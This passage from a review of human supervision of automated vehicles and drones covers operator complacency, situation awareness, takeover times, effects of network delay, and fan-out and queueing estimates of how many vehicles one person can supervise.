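*Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues, 2013) studied boredom over a more realistic period. Participants supervised several simulated vehicles for four hours. The vehicles divided the work among themselves, sometimes imperfectly, and needed human input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes.

Participants became less able to stay focused on the task as the session went on, and were distracted for almost half of it. But their reaction times to prompts from the system generally got shorter, perhaps because of practice, so reaction times alone would not have revealed the loss of attention.

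Distraction didn't always lead to poor results. The second-best performer was distracted for almost a third of the session but checked the screen at regular intervals, and scored only 1% below the best. Cummings and colleagues thought the findings had implications for choosing staff as well as designing systems. Regular checks are a sensible strategy when problems can wait. A supervisor who looks at the screen every five minutes can redirect a drone that has finished its search area, but will probably be too late to save one drifting towards a ridge.

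### Watching instead of acting

An operator can look at the right display and still not understand the situation. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, tested this with a car navigation task. Participants chose routes with an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to recommend a decision. In the five conditions, they worked alone, received the system's advice, approved its choice, could veto its choice, or left the decision entirely to it. The system then failed, and participants had to decide for themselves.

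People who had relied on full automation took longer to decide after the failure than those who had worked manually. The delay was smaller in the intermediate conditions. Slower decisions went with lower situation awareness. Participants perceived the basic facts about as well as before, but they understood less of what the information meant. They also didn't find the more automated versions significantly less work.

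Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the shift from active to passive processing. Inattention alone would explain the result poorly, since participants still took in the facts. The result also fits the well-known finding that people remember an answer better if they produce it themselves. For example, a supervisor who draws a drone's search lines knows why they avoid a certain gully, while one who only approves the software's lines may see the gap on the map without knowing the reason for it.

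The experiment tested choices between routes, which are more like planning a drone's mission than steering it. Its results support keeping people involved in decisions, but they can't show how much awareness of the system a drone pilot would lose by not handling the controls.

### Missing feedback

Automation can also hide a problem by compensating for it. Suppose one of the search drone's motors is wearing out and loses 5% of its thrust every minute, and the software can make up for a loss of up to 30%. For six minutes the drone flies level and looks healthy on the supervisor's screen. Then the software can no longer compensate, the drone tips over, and the supervisor takes over an aircraft that is already almost out of control.

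A person flying by hand would probably have noticed the extra stick movement needed to keep the drone level, but the supervisor can't, because the software makes the corrections. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to detect unusual changes as well as bad results, and to "fail obviously". This conflicts with the usual preference for machines that degrade gracefully. A drone that compensates for damage is safer for as long as it can do so, but it should still report how much it is correcting.

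### What distance adds

A pilot on board can hear an engine change pitch, feel turbulence and smell burning. A remote supervisor gets only what the sensors measure, the data link carries and the designer chooses to display, and gets it after a delay. Without a vibration sensor, the supervisor may have no sign of a loose propeller until the drone starts to wander.

The camera shows only part of the scene. If it points straight down from height $h$ and has a viewing angle $\theta$, it covers a strip of flat ground with width:

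$$w = 2h\tan(\theta/2)$$

From 100 metres, a camera with a 40-degree view covers a strip about 73 metres wide. If the supervisor zooms in to 10 degrees to examine a warm patch, the strip shrinks to about 17 metres. The patch becomes clearer, but the supervisor can no longer see the power line beside it and may lose track of which way the camera is pointing.

A supervisor responsible for several vehicles sees even less of each one. Someone who checks four drones in turn, for 15 seconds each, leaves every drone unwatched for 45 seconds at a time. A drone flying at 15 metres per second travels 675 metres in that time. When the supervisor returns to a drone, they have to remember its task and work out what has changed, without confusing it with the other three.

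*Human–Robot Interaction Literature Review* (Bray-Miners, Ste-Croix and Morton, 2012) covers 53 publications and was written for the Canadian defence department. In general, giving an operator more vehicles raised workload and lowered situation awareness, but the effect on performance was inconsistent. One likely reason is that good automation keeps the mission going even when its supervisor knows little about what is happening. The supervisor's poor awareness then affects the mission only if the automation needs help.

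### Trust and complacency

Complacency means checking a machine less often than its reliability justifies. A complacent operator may be working hard on something else. Some reduction in checking is reasonable, since examining every decision of a reliable machine wastes time. But people rarely see a reliable machine make mistakes. If a drone's software makes one serious mistake in 1,000 decisions, and the supervisor sees 50 decisions a shift, a mistake will occur about once in 20 shifts, which leaves the supervisor plenty of time to form the habit of agreeing.

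Chen and colleagues describe a 2008 experiment by Dietrich Manzey and colleagues in which software helped people diagnose faults while they also responded to messages. The software improved performance on both tasks. But when it gave a wrong diagnosis, about half the participants followed it. Participants who had used the highest level of automation also performed worse when they returned to manual work. Manzey and colleagues recommended medium levels of automation where people need to keep their manual skills.

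A second automated aid can protect against such mistakes, but only if it keeps working when the first one fails. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025) reports an experiment in simulated air traffic control, in which one aid highlighted aircraft that might come too close to each other and a more powerful one did more of the work. The results suggest that reliable highlighting could help people when the more powerful aid failed. When the highlighting failed too, people were worse at detecting the failure, apparently because they had relied on it to show them where to look.

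The same could happen on a search drone that draws boxes around warm shapes and also decides which of them are people. If both functions depend on one fogged thermal camera, an empty screen will look like confirmation that nobody is there.

Too little trust is also a problem. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study in which operators performed worse with computer help because they still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer added to their work. Bainbridge also advised against making a machine fail more often to keep its operators alert, because they would stop trusting it.

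Recent research on car drivers suggests that people may not realise how much awareness they have lost. *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* (Downes, 2025) describes a Macquarie University study in which drivers who used automation overestimated their awareness and readiness to respond, and recognised hazards more slowly than people who were driving actively. A remote supervisor of a driverless car would have fewer cues to correct a false impression than these drivers, who were in the driving seat.

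Drivers' awareness also depends on what they do with the time that automation frees. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of earlier research, concluded that awareness deteriorates compared with manual driving when people do other things. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, report that in some studies of cars that still require supervision, drivers looked away from the road much more often with the automation on, but that the findings are inconsistent. Whether drivers use the opportunity automation gives them to look away depends on the person and the task.

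### Ways to measure awareness

Because people misjudge their own awareness, researchers often test it directly. The standard method is Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT. The experimenter freezes a simulation without warning, blanks the screens and asks questions, such as which drone has the least battery left and whether it can still get home. The experimenter then checks the answers against the simulator's records. The questions can cover all three of Endsley's levels, so an experiment can separate what people saw from what they understood.

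Other measures capture different parts of the problem.

| Measure | What it can show in a drone search | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze and ask | Whether the supervisor knows each drone's position, condition and likely next move | Knowledge of where to find an answer quickly |
| Ask with the screens still on | How quickly the supervisor can find or recall an answer | Awareness before the question directed attention to the subject |
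| Eye tracking | Which video feeds the supervisor looked at, and for how long | Whether the supervisor understood them |
| Performance | How soon the supervisor notices a drone off course | The cause, which could be low awareness, poor skill or slow controls |
| Self-rating | How confident the supervisor feels | Misplaced confidence |

Freezing the task suits a simulator but would be dangerous during a real flight. Eye tracking doesn't interrupt the task, but a supervisor can stare at a video while thinking about something else. An experiment that combines the two can distinguish a supervisor who never looked at the battery gauge from one who looked but didn't realise the drone would run out of power.

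### More automation, harder recovery

If automation makes people lose track, more of it should make it harder for them to recover from a failure. Christopher Wickens and colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. The main evidence for it is a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, published in 2014. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, three of whom wrote the meta-analysis with Huiyang Li, defend it in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020). "DOA" stands for degree of automation, which rises when a machine does more at any stage of a task or takes over a later stage, such as choosing what to do.

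The 2014 analysis ranked the versions of automation within each experiment from least to most automated and compared that order with the results. A correlation of +1 means a measure always rose with more automation, −1 means it always fell, and 0 means there was no overall pattern.

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
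| Performance after a failure | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload reported by participants | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

People tended to do better with more automation while it worked, and worse when it failed and they had to do the task by hand. The correlations describe how consistent each pattern was, not how large the losses were. The evidence on workload is weaker than the analysis's reported p-value of about 0.05 suggests, because the test statistic corresponds to about 0.11, which is not significant. The result for awareness is borderline, and two of the 11 experiments found that awareness improved.

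The trade-off seemed strongest when automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. In six experiments that spanned this change, the correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. The second correlation is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because it appears to rest on only two of the six experiments, both by Onnasch, Manzey and a colleague. It is still consistent with Endsley and Kiris's explanation that people understand a situation better when they make the decisions.

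In one experiment in the analysis, Li, Wickens and colleagues had people control a simulated robot arm with different stages of automation. As automation increased, routine performance rose, and workload and situation awareness fell, each with a perfect correlation. No other experiment in the analysis showed such a consistent loss of awareness.

### Does it happen to experts?

Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students as participants. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning doubted that the results would apply to professionals in complicated workplaces, and tested this with licensed crews in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant (*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, 2020). Eight crews followed procedures for testing the plant's pressure-relief system, either manually or with one of three degrees of help from software. In each scenario, a valve stuck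 open.

The crews' situation awareness rose with automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. Neither their workload nor their performance in dealing with the valve changed significantly.

*Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) had already described similar results from other control-room studies. In a 2009 study, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to 50% reactor power while operators who had never used such a system dealt with its failures. Experts identified 17 probable cases of operators being out of the loop, but Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that performance did not drop as expected. In a 2002 experiment at the French utility EDF, automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no effect on workload, awareness or performance after a failure. However, most of the participants were engineers, they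 worked alone, and they didn't have to use the software.

A third study raised doubts about the scale itself. Experts had classified six realistic plant scenarios by their level of automation. When Jamieson and Skraaning tried to reproduce the classification from records of what the automatic devices did, they could rank the scenarios in almost any order by changing the formula. In a reply to a critic, they argue that simple and complex systems differ in kind, so researchers can't reliably predict performance in one from experiments on the other.

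Wickens and colleagues made five objections to the 2020 study. The most important is that the lumberjack effect concerns failures of the automation, but in the simulator the valve failed while the procedure software kept working. Software that helps crews manage faults could well improve their response to a stuck valve.

They also objected to the measure of awareness, in which crews judged after each scenario which plant readings had been important. A drone supervisor could pass such a test by saying that battery level matters, without knowing that one drone has only five minutes left. The reported gain in awareness was also only borderline significant (p = 0.05).

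The other objections were that eight crews may be too few to reveal a difference, that the study did not measure routine performance, and that Jamieson and Skraaning gave too little weight to the crews' opinions. When the software did more of the work, crews rated their cooperation with it as worse and reported more out-of-the-loop problems. Jamieson and Skraaning answered the criticism in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020) and maintained that the trade-off lacks support in complex workplaces.

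| | Typical laboratory experiment | The nuclear simulator experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Students | Licensed crews |
| What failed | The automation | A valve in the plant |
| Awareness measure | Questions about the situation, or revealing errors | Judgements of which readings were important |
| Routine performance | Usually measured | Not measured |

Both sides may be right about different failures. If a search drone loses a motor while its software is working, automation that holds the drone steady gives the supervisor time to think. If the software classifies a bank of fog as open sky, a supervisor who has left every decision to it is badly placed to notice the error. Jamieson and Skraaning's results are a good reason not to assume that automation always harms experts, but their crews never faced a failure of the automation itself, so the results are weak evidence that experts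 can safely recover from one.

Neither kind of experiment reproduces the rare, unexpected failure that Bainbridge had in mind. Most of these experiments present several failures in a short time, and people usually detect later failures better than the first. The nuclear crews faced a stuck valve in scenario after scenario, so they probably came to expect one, unlike a supervisor whose drone has flown without trouble for six months.

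There is little evidence from military personnel supervising simulated drones. Jamieson and Skraaning point to two such studies, from 2007 and 2009, in which more automation did not significantly reduce awareness. But the 2009 study had only six participants and the 2007 study had three for each level of automation, so both could easily have missed a serious loss of awareness. In both, performance tended to be worse with high automation under difficult conditions, though not significantly.

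## How long does a person need to take over, and how well do they do it?

Drivers in automated cars usually act within about three seconds of a request to take over, but they need about seven seconds to understand the traffic around them. A remote operator has to build the same understanding from video, often without having followed the journey. Researchers have measured remote takeovers much less than in-car ones, but their results suggest that a moving vehicle should normally make itself safe before handing over the steering.

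### Four times that are easy to confuse

Suppose a remote operator is answering a message when a self-driving delivery van sends a request for help near roadworks. An experimenter timing the takeover could stop the timer at any of four moments.

| Time until the operator... | How an experimenter can measure it |
|---|---|
| notices the request | A camera records when the operator's eyes leave the message |
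| touches the controls | A sensor detects a hand on the wheel or a foot on a pedal |
| understands the scene | The operator correctly reports where other road users are and what they are about to do |
| returns to stable control | The van holds its lane and speed without large corrections |

The operator may not reach these points in this order. For example, a driver can grab the wheel after two seconds without knowing that a cyclist is coming up on the left.

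"Takeover time" usually means the time from the request to the start of manual driving, as defined in an international standard. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) explain that researchers interpret "the start of manual driving" in two ways. Some measure until the driver puts a hand on the wheel or presses a button, while others measure until the first deliberate input, usually turning the wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way. Liang and colleagues prefer the later point because reaching for the wheel is closer to a reflex. But a startled jerk of the wheel also exceeds 2 degrees, so neither measure shows whether the driver has understood the situation.

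### What in-car experiments found

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Take-over time ran from the request, or from a dangerous event if there was no request, to the driver's first braking, steering or button press. The studies reported 520 average times for different groups and conditions, with a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds. Individual drivers varied more than this, because each average combines fast and slow people.

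Average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so they had no reason to hurry.

To find out what changes the takeover time, Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of conditions within the same experiments.

| Change in conditions | Average effect on takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available | +1.35 s |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
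| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with staying alert | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 s |
| Hands-free visual task, such as watching a film | +0.29 s |
| Request the driver could anticipate | −0.54 s |
| Any request, compared with none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration, compared with a visual signal alone | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic, anticipation and the type of signal are less certain, because each comes from five or fewer studies. Age had no consistent effect, perhaps because older drivers made up for slower reactions by being more cautious.

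Drivers took over more slowly when they had more time to respond. An earlier review by Eriksson and Stanton, which Zhang and colleagues cite, found an average takeover time of 1.14 seconds when drivers had 3 seconds to respond, and 3.04 seconds when they had 7. With more time, people check their mirrors or adjust their seat before they take over. The 2.72-second average therefore depends partly on the deadlines experimenters chose.

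It is also a poor guide to the slowest drivers, who matter most for safety. A few people take much longer than the rest, and the averages leave out anyone who never responded. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. Zhang and colleagues warn against using their results to decide how much time is safe.

Drivers of real cars can be faster. Liang and colleagues calculated an average takeover time of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers. The people taking over were probably test drivers already watching the road, so the average is a poor guide to how quickly someone reading a book would take over.

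### Why a fast response can be a bad takeover

Urgency makes people respond faster, but also makes them act before they understand the situation. In a 2013 experiment by Christian Gold and colleagues, drivers who had 5 seconds to respond took over after 2.10 seconds on average, and those who had 7 seconds took over after 2.89. The researchers still recommended giving drivers at least 7 seconds, and found that drivers' awareness was poor even with that long. Zhang and colleagues cite several experiments in which drivers under time pressure or a high mental workload responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard.

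In the roadworks example, an operator might swerve around a barrier within two seconds and hit the cyclist. An operator who checked the left-hand camera and slowed down first might take five seconds but would handle the takeover much better.

Researchers have not agreed on how to score the quality of a takeover. Liang and colleagues found 38 indicators in the literature, including lane position, acceleration and comfort. Some of them conflict. For example, a driver who brakes hard may score well for staying clear of the obstacle ahead but alarm the passengers and surprise the driver behind. Without a common standard, researchers cannot calculate a meaningful average for the time it takes to return to stable control.

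Liang and colleagues propose giving each driver the takeover time the software predicts, plus a buffer. They compared ten studies that recommended a total time and found that the recommendation exceeded the average takeover time of 2.65 seconds by 6.00 seconds. The recommended total, about 8.7 seconds, is closer to the time people need to understand a scene than to the time they need to reach for the wheel.

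Even this buffer may be too short. In eight of the ten studies, the recommended time was the longest or the only one the researchers tried, so they could not tell whether drivers would have done better with more time. But if the request comes very early, a driver who sees nothing wrong may take it for a false alarm and ignore it.

### Why the in-car figures may not carry over

A remote operator lacks the sounds, movement and wide view that a driver in the car has, and may never have seen the vehicle or street before. A driver who has been reading still knows roughly where the journey started and whether it was raining. Remote operators should therefore take longer to understand the scene, but not necessarily to notice a request or press a button.

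Some differences favour the remote operator. Someone who answers requests all day gets practice, which cut takeover times by a second in Zhang and colleagues' analysis, and an employer can forbid handheld phones at the desk. Not feeling the vehicle move may also matter little at low speed. In the German Aerospace Center's *Study on remote driving of vehicles* (2025), simulating the vehicle's motion gave remote drivers no measurable advantage in slow driving.

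The in-car average is therefore a reasonable guide to how soon an attentive remote operator might touch the controls, but a poor guide to when the operator will be ready to use them.

### Understanding a road from video

Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020) report that visually distracted drivers need about 7 seconds to regain awareness of the situation. They studied awareness by showing 32 people animated clips of traffic from a driver's viewpoint. People who watch such clips and then place the cars on a plan of the road make fewer mistakes when the clips are longer. Participants are in nearly the same position as a remote operator, who also starts with an unfamiliar scene on a screen.

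Remote operators probably need more than seven seconds, though. The viewers watched animations without the blur and blockiness of compressed live video, and they did not have to drive afterwards. The time also depends on what the operator needs to know. A still image can show where a car is, but the operator has to watch it move to judge its speed, and a lorry may hide a side road for longer than any of these clips lasted.

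Extra video does not necessarily help people take over faster. In the doctoral thesis *Situation Awareness of Remote Vehicle Operators*, Mutzenich (2022) tested the effect of adding a rear-view picture to the forward view. People who had the extra picture understood the scene less well, possibly because they had to divide a limited viewing time between two pictures.

Poor picture quality also slows reactions. In a 2022 study by Hoffmann and colleagues, heavy compression significantly lengthened reaction times, and participants judged the worst pictures unsuitable for remote driving. With milder compression, they noticed the drop in quality, but their reactions were not measurably slower.

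### How quickly drone pilots respond

NASA has timed in detail how drone pilots, working remotely, respond to alerts from ACAS Xu, a system that warns them about other aircraft and suggests how to avoid them. It gives two kinds of alert that require action.

| | Corrective alert | Resolution advisory |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | The aircraft will come too close unless the pilot acts | A collision may be imminent |
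| Who chooses the manoeuvre | The pilot, with guidance | The system |
| Contact with air traffic control | Before the manoeuvre | After the manoeuvre |
| Time to send the first command | About 17 s on average | Limit of 5 s |

*UAS Pilot Assessments of Display and Alerting for the Airborne Collision Avoidance* (Smith, Rorie and colleagues, 2020) describes a test with 16 active-duty drone pilots. Each pilot flew a simulated MQ-9, a large military drone, in four runs of about 45 minutes each. Every run included six encounters that would have ended in a collision if the pilot had done nothing.

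In this test and an earlier one, NASA found that pilots took an average of 17.0 to 18.4 seconds to send the first command after a corrective alert. It made no difference whether the traffic appeared on the main display or on a separate screen. Pilots responded about 5 seconds faster to aircraft that only radar could detect. The radar probably detected these aircraft later, so pilots, like drivers, may have responded faster because they had less time.

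The 17-second response is much longer than the drivers' 2.72 seconds, but it includes much more work. A timeline by NASA (2016) divides the response into calling air traffic control, getting approval, starting to edit the route and sending the change to the aircraft, which then has to complete the manoeuvre. A drone flying at 120 knots covers about a kilometre in 17 seconds, so the alert has to come well before the drone reaches the danger.

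There is much less evidence on how soon drone pilots carry out a controller's direct instruction. The 17-second figure can't be used for this, because a pilot who is given an instruction doesn't have to work out a manoeuvre or ask for approval.

In a NASA simulation, pilots struggled to respond to urgent advisories within the 5-second limit, especially when they had to turn, or turn and change altitude together. *A human-in-the-loop evaluation of ACAS Xu* (Rorie, Smith and colleagues, 2020) describes a later test in which the control station filled in the new heading and altitude, and the pilot only had to check them and click "Send". Pilots in that test consistently met the limit for the first advisory. The automatic entry probably helped, although the two tests may have differed in other ways.

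Pilots responded quickly at first, but they complied much less often when the system changed the target heading during a turn. Some said the new heading seemed redundant because the aircraft was already turning. Most pilots also opposed letting the system carry out the manoeuvre by itself because they wanted to be able to stop it from doing something undesirable.

Slow responses explain only some of the failures. *User Evaluation by Remote Pilots of Two Types of Detect-and-Avoid Systems* (Stroeve, Tanevska and colleagues, 2026) describes cases from simulations of an early version of ACAS Xu in which drones came too close to other aircraft. In some, the pilot spent too long talking to air traffic control. In others, the pilot chose a poor manoeuvre or turned back towards the original route too soon, mistakes that a faster response would not have prevented.

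### The cost of coming from another vehicle

The pilots in the 2020 test each flew one aircraft, so their response times do not include the time needed to switch between vehicles. An operator who is busy with another vehicle has to leave it in a safe state before working out what the next one is doing. If it takes 6 seconds to make one drone hover and 8 seconds to understand the next one's situation, the operator is ready to act on the second drone after 14 seconds.

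The operator may also wrongly assume that something true only of the first vehicle, such as the wind direction or the side on which a ground team is working, applies to the next one. Measuring response times would not detect this mistake. None of the takeover studies described here measured either effect, and an employer who plans staffing from single-vehicle response times will underestimate the wait.

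### What delay does to steering

An operator who steers a vehicle directly relies on a continuous loop of steering, seeing the effect and correcting, which delay disrupts. If the delivery van drifts left, the operator steers right. For half a second the picture still shows the van drifting, so the operator steers further. By the time the first correction appears on screen, the operator has already sent the second, and the van swings too far right. The operator can avoid this by moving the van a little and waiting, as the operators of remote arms did, but the van must then go slowly.

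The effects of delay grow with speed. If the total delay is 300 milliseconds, a van moving at 15 metres per second travels 4.5 metres between an event and the earliest a command could reach it, even if the operator reacts instantly.

In *Driving Through the Network* (2026), Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer tested 25 people in a driving simulator with road scenes such as a construction site and pedestrians getting off a bus. They also summarize a 2019 experiment by Neumeier and colleagues, which included slower manoeuvres such as parking. In *Human Responses to Network Latency in Level 4 Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* (2026), Han, Kim and colleagues studied what happened when another vehicle suddenly cut in front of a remotely driven car.

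| Study | Delay | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neumeier and colleagues | 150 ms | No added delay | No significant loss of driving performance |
| Neumeier and colleagues | 300 ms | No added delay | Clearly worse in complex tasks, such as steering around cones, but often tolerable in slow or simple ones |
| Han and colleagues | About 300 ms, with an unstable connection | Under 50 ms | Large steering inputs rose from 55% to 76% |
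| Trautmannsheimer and colleagues | About 500–700 ms | 413 ms | Higher workload and modestly worse performance |

The delays in these rows are not directly comparable. Neumeier and colleagues report added delay, Han and colleagues report a signal's round trip over the network, and Trautmannsheimer and colleagues include the time the equipment took to process and display the picture. The last experiment can't show how much the first 413 milliseconds worsened driving, because every participant had at least that much delay.

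In Han and colleagues' study, the car also crossed lane markings more often with the poor connection, even in the minute before the other vehicle cut in, when the average count rose from 14.7 to 23.8. Nearly 15 crossings a minute with a good connection is implausibly high for a trained driver, so the software probably counted every slight touch of a line. The increase is therefore more informative than the totals. Six members of the research staff did all the driving. The poor connection combined delay with variations in delay and lost data, so the study can't isolate the effect of delay.

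Picture quality matters as well as delay. Trautmannsheimer and colleagues found that, with a moderately compressed picture, adding 300 milliseconds of delay left average speed within 2 kilometres per hour of the best case. They could not establish this with a heavily compressed picture. Similar speed does not prove equally safe driving, because a remote driver who does not slow down for a long delay might be taking more risk.

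These results do not support a single safe limit on delay. A delay of 300 milliseconds may be acceptable for moving a van around a car park but too long for steering it between cones at speed.

### Why delay matters less for a question

The van can also keep control of the steering and request only permission to cross a solid line to get past a parked lorry. If the operator takes 8 seconds to study the scene and answer, a delay of 300 milliseconds makes the exchange about 4% longer. The van's software then steers, using sensor data that reaches it almost immediately. If the operator steered directly, the same delay would affect every correction of the wheel.

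Han and colleagues recommend that the operator give an instruction such as "change lane" instead of steering. Their reasoning is sound, but they did not test the recommendation in their experiment.

An operator's answer can still be out of date by the time the van receives it. If the van's question is whether the oncoming lane is empty, a car may appear while the operator is typing "yes". A safer question is about something that will not change in a few seconds, such as whether the lorry is parked or waiting at a light. The van should then check for oncoming traffic itself, just before it pulls out.

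### Whether to stop before asking

If the van is travelling at 15 metres per second and its operator needs 8 seconds to understand the scene, it covers 120 metres first:

$$15 \times 8 = 120 \text{ metres}$$

It will also need room to stop if the operator decides that it cannot go on. With $v$ for speed, $t$ for the time needed to understand the scene and $b$ for the rate of braking, the total distance is:

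$$D = vt + \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

The table assumes fairly firm braking of 3 metres per second squared and ignores network delay and the time it takes to press the pedal.

| Speed | Distance while the operator works out the scene | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s | 120 m | 38 m | 158 m |
| 10 m/s | 80 m | 17 m | 97 m |
| 5 m/s | 40 m | 4 m | 44 m |
| 2 m/s | 16 m | 1 m | 17 m |

Suppose the van's sensors detect the roadworks from 100 metres away. At 15 metres per second, the van would reach them in less than 7 seconds, before the operator understood what was on the screen. It could stop with 62 metres to spare if it braked on its own. At 10 metres per second, an operator who took 8 seconds to respond could just stop it in time, but one who took 12 could not. Designers therefore have to plan for slow operators as well as average ones.

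The van can send its request as it starts to brake. It will then stop after 5 seconds, when the operator still needs 3 more seconds to understand the scene. If the operator answers slowly, the van waits longer but travels no farther. Trautmannsheimer and colleagues describe stopping before the handover as the rule for cars that can drive without a human ready to take over. Under the SAE standard for automated driving, such a car has to reach a minimal risk condition before it switches off its automation, so a remote driver takes over a vehicle that has already stopped.

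The van doesn't have to stop if it sends its request early enough. If a map shows the roadworks 2 kilometres ahead, the operator has more than two minutes to look at them before the van arrives, and the van needs to slow down only if no answer comes. Slowing to walking pace may also be enough when the question is simple and the road is quiet.

Stopping can be dangerous on a level crossing or in a fast motorway lane, so the software needs to choose where to stop as well as when. A fixed-wing drone can't stop in flight, and circling while its pilot assesses the situation is safe only if the surrounding air is clear. If another aircraft is 10 seconds away, a pilot who needs 17 seconds to arrange a manoeuvre cannot act in time, so the drone has to offer a ready-made escape manoeuvre or turn away by itself.

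## How many vehicles can one person supervise?

A vehicle that can make itself safe can wait while its supervisor deals with another one, so one person can supervise several. The number depends mainly on how long each vehicle can work alone and how much of the supervisor's time it then needs. It also depends on what happens when several vehicles need help at the same time, which simple estimates leave out.

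Published figures differ widely. NASA and the air taxi company Wisk recently tested one person with three simulated aircraft, one commander in a military field trial had about 100 drones and rovers, and Hardin and Goodrich's supervisors had 200 simulated searchers. The figures don't contradict one another, because these people had very different jobs.

### The basic formula

Neglect time, $NT$, is how long a robot can work acceptably without human attention. Interaction time, $IT$, is how long a person must then attend to it before leaving it alone again. Suppose a search drone takes 270 seconds to cover its assigned ground, and the supervisor takes 30 seconds to give it a new area. While that drone works, the supervisor has time to redirect nine others. Fan-out, the number of robots one person can operate at once, is therefore 10:

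$$FO = \frac{NT}{IT} + 1 = \frac{270}{30} + 1 = 10$$

Dan Olsen, Michael Goodrich and colleagues developed this formula for ground robots in the early 2000s. It applies to identical vehicles that work independently, but the same reasoning works for mixed fleets. Each drone takes up 30 seconds in every 300, or 10% of the supervisor's time. A ground robot that works for 60 seconds and then needs 60 seconds of steering takes up 50%, which leaves time for five drones.

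Neglect time also depends on what counts as acceptable work. If the drone has to stay very close to its search line in gusty wind, it might need a correction every 60 seconds. Fan-out then falls to 3, even with the same drone and supervisor.

Even when both times are right, one person could supervise 10 drones only under ideal conditions. The drones would have to request help strictly in turn, and the supervisor would have to notice each request immediately and never take a break. Several studies have found that operators perform significantly worse when they are busy more than 70% of the time. If each drone takes up 10% of the supervisor's time, that would reduce the limit to seven.

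### Adding the time vehicles spend waiting

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added waiting time, $WT$, to the formula:

$$FO = \frac{NT}{IT + WT} + 1$$

A vehicle may wait because the operator is helping another one, or because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs help. The time an operator takes to understand the problem, including the time to reorient after working on another vehicle, counts as interaction time. If each drone in the example waits 30 seconds, the estimate falls to:

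$$FO = \frac{270}{30 + 30} + 1 = 5.5$$

In practice that means five drones, half the original number.

The new formula counts waiting as if it used up the supervisor's time. But while one drone waits, the supervisor is working on another, and the formula already counts that work as the other drone's interaction time. The figure of 5.5 is therefore better understood as an estimate that includes a penalty for making vehicles wait than as an exact calculation of the supervisor's capacity. Cummings and Mitchell offer the formula as a more conservative upper limit, not a prediction. Waiting times also grow with the size of the fleet, so a designer can't measure them with four vehicles and assume they would be the same with ten.

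Cummings and Mitchell measured waiting by having 12 people each supervise four simulated aircraft on a mission to destroy enemy air defences. Nine were military officers or trainees, and nine had some piloting experience. The aircraft flew themselves along planned routes, and participants changed the plans when threats or targets moved. Each person completed a quiet session with seven changes of plan and a busy one with 13.

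Each participant used one of four displays. One showed the schedule as a table and another as a timeline. A third added warnings of busy periods and suggestions for avoiding them. The fourth, which was the most automated, armed and fired weapons unless the participant objected within 30 seconds.

| What delayed the aircraft | Average delay |
|---|---|
| The operator was working out and sending a solution | 82 s |
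| The operator was busy with another aircraft | 35 s |
| The operator had not noticed the problem | 264 s |

Unnoticed problems caused by far the longest delays. Cummings and Mitchell recorded this kind of delay only when operators were doing nothing else, so they had time to help but had lost track of which aircraft needed it.

Including the waits lowered the estimated capacity for the busy session by 36% with the most automated display and by up to 67% with the others. The display with suggestions, which was designed to reduce workload, did badly because participants fixated on rearranging the schedule to avoid future busy periods and neglected aircraft that already needed help.

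The exact percentages are uncertain because only three people used each display and the simulation ran several times faster than a real mission. But the experiment is good evidence that a formula based only on neglect and interaction times can greatly overestimate how many vehicles one person can supervise. *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (Perkins, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about the older fan-out models, partly because their variables mix up what the robot can do with how the person behaves. Interaction time, for example, may be long because the robot has a hard problem or because the supervisor is slow.

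### Queues

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives a better estimate of how long vehicles wait. In the simplest model that fits this problem, each of $N$ drones works for a random time that averages $NT$, then joins a queue for one supervisor. The time needed to help it is also random and averages $IT$. The probability that no drone needs help, $p_0$, is given by:

$$\frac{1}{p_0} = \sum_{n=0}^{N} \frac{N!}{(N-n)!}\left(\frac{IT}{NT}\right)^n$$

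The supervisor is busy for the remaining $1-p_0$ of the time. Each drone therefore gets a turn every $N \times IT/(1-p_0)$ seconds on average. Subtracting the time it spends working and being helped leaves the average wait:

$$W = \frac{N \times IT}{1-p_0} - NT - IT$$

With the same 270 and 30 seconds as before, the results are as follows.

| Drones | Share of time the supervisor is busy | Average wait for attention |
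|---|---|---|
| 5 | 48% | 16 s |
| 8 | 71% | 38 s |
| 10 | 83% | 61 s |
| 15 | 98% | 159 s |

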